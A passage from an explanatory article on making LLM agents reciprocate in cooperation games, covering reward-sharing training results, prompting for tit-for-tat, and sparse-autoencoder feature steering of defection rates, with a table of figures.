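The method is not yet dependable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in selfish play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. The trained Qwen model also took somewhat more than its share from unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 to their 37.1. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing firms may not want to share, but the finished model can play without them.

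Instructions alone can achieve part of this. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat, it did so reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two negotiation games they tested, where it is harder to judge what counts as a defection.

### Changing a model's internal features

Researchers can also influence a model's moves without training it or rewording the prompt. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder for this, a separate network that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature might be active in text about sacrifice, for example. While the model processes the prompt, the experimenter adds a multiple of the chosen feature to its internal activity, or subtracts it, and the model then answers from the altered state.

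Chojnacki measured only the fourth move of three small open-weight models, after each of the 64 possible three-round histories. The table shows the average probability of defecting.

| Model and feature | Feature added | No steering | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, "sacrifice" | 22% | 55% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B, "good faith/bad faith" | 47% | 70% | 75% |

Adding the good-faith feature lowers defection by 23 percentage points compared with the unsteered model. Chojnacki's abstract gives a reduction of 28 points, which is the difference between adding the feature and subtracting it. A feature's name also does not reliably predict its effect. Steering Gemma-2B with a feature for "trust" hardly changed its moves, and it defected 47% of the time when steered in one direction and 50% in the other.

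The average defection rate over all histories cannot show whether a steered model reciprocates. The partner defected in the last round of exactly half the histories, so a tit-for-tat player would defect 50% of the time, as would a model that chose at random. The sacrifice feature's average of 22% is more informative, because even if all those defections answered a defection by the partner, the model retaliated only 44% of the time. Adding the feature therefore made Gemma-2B cooperate after most defections, and a constant defector could exploit it. The good-faith feature's average of 47% is compatible with good reciprocity, but only separate defection rates after cooperation and after defection could confirm it.
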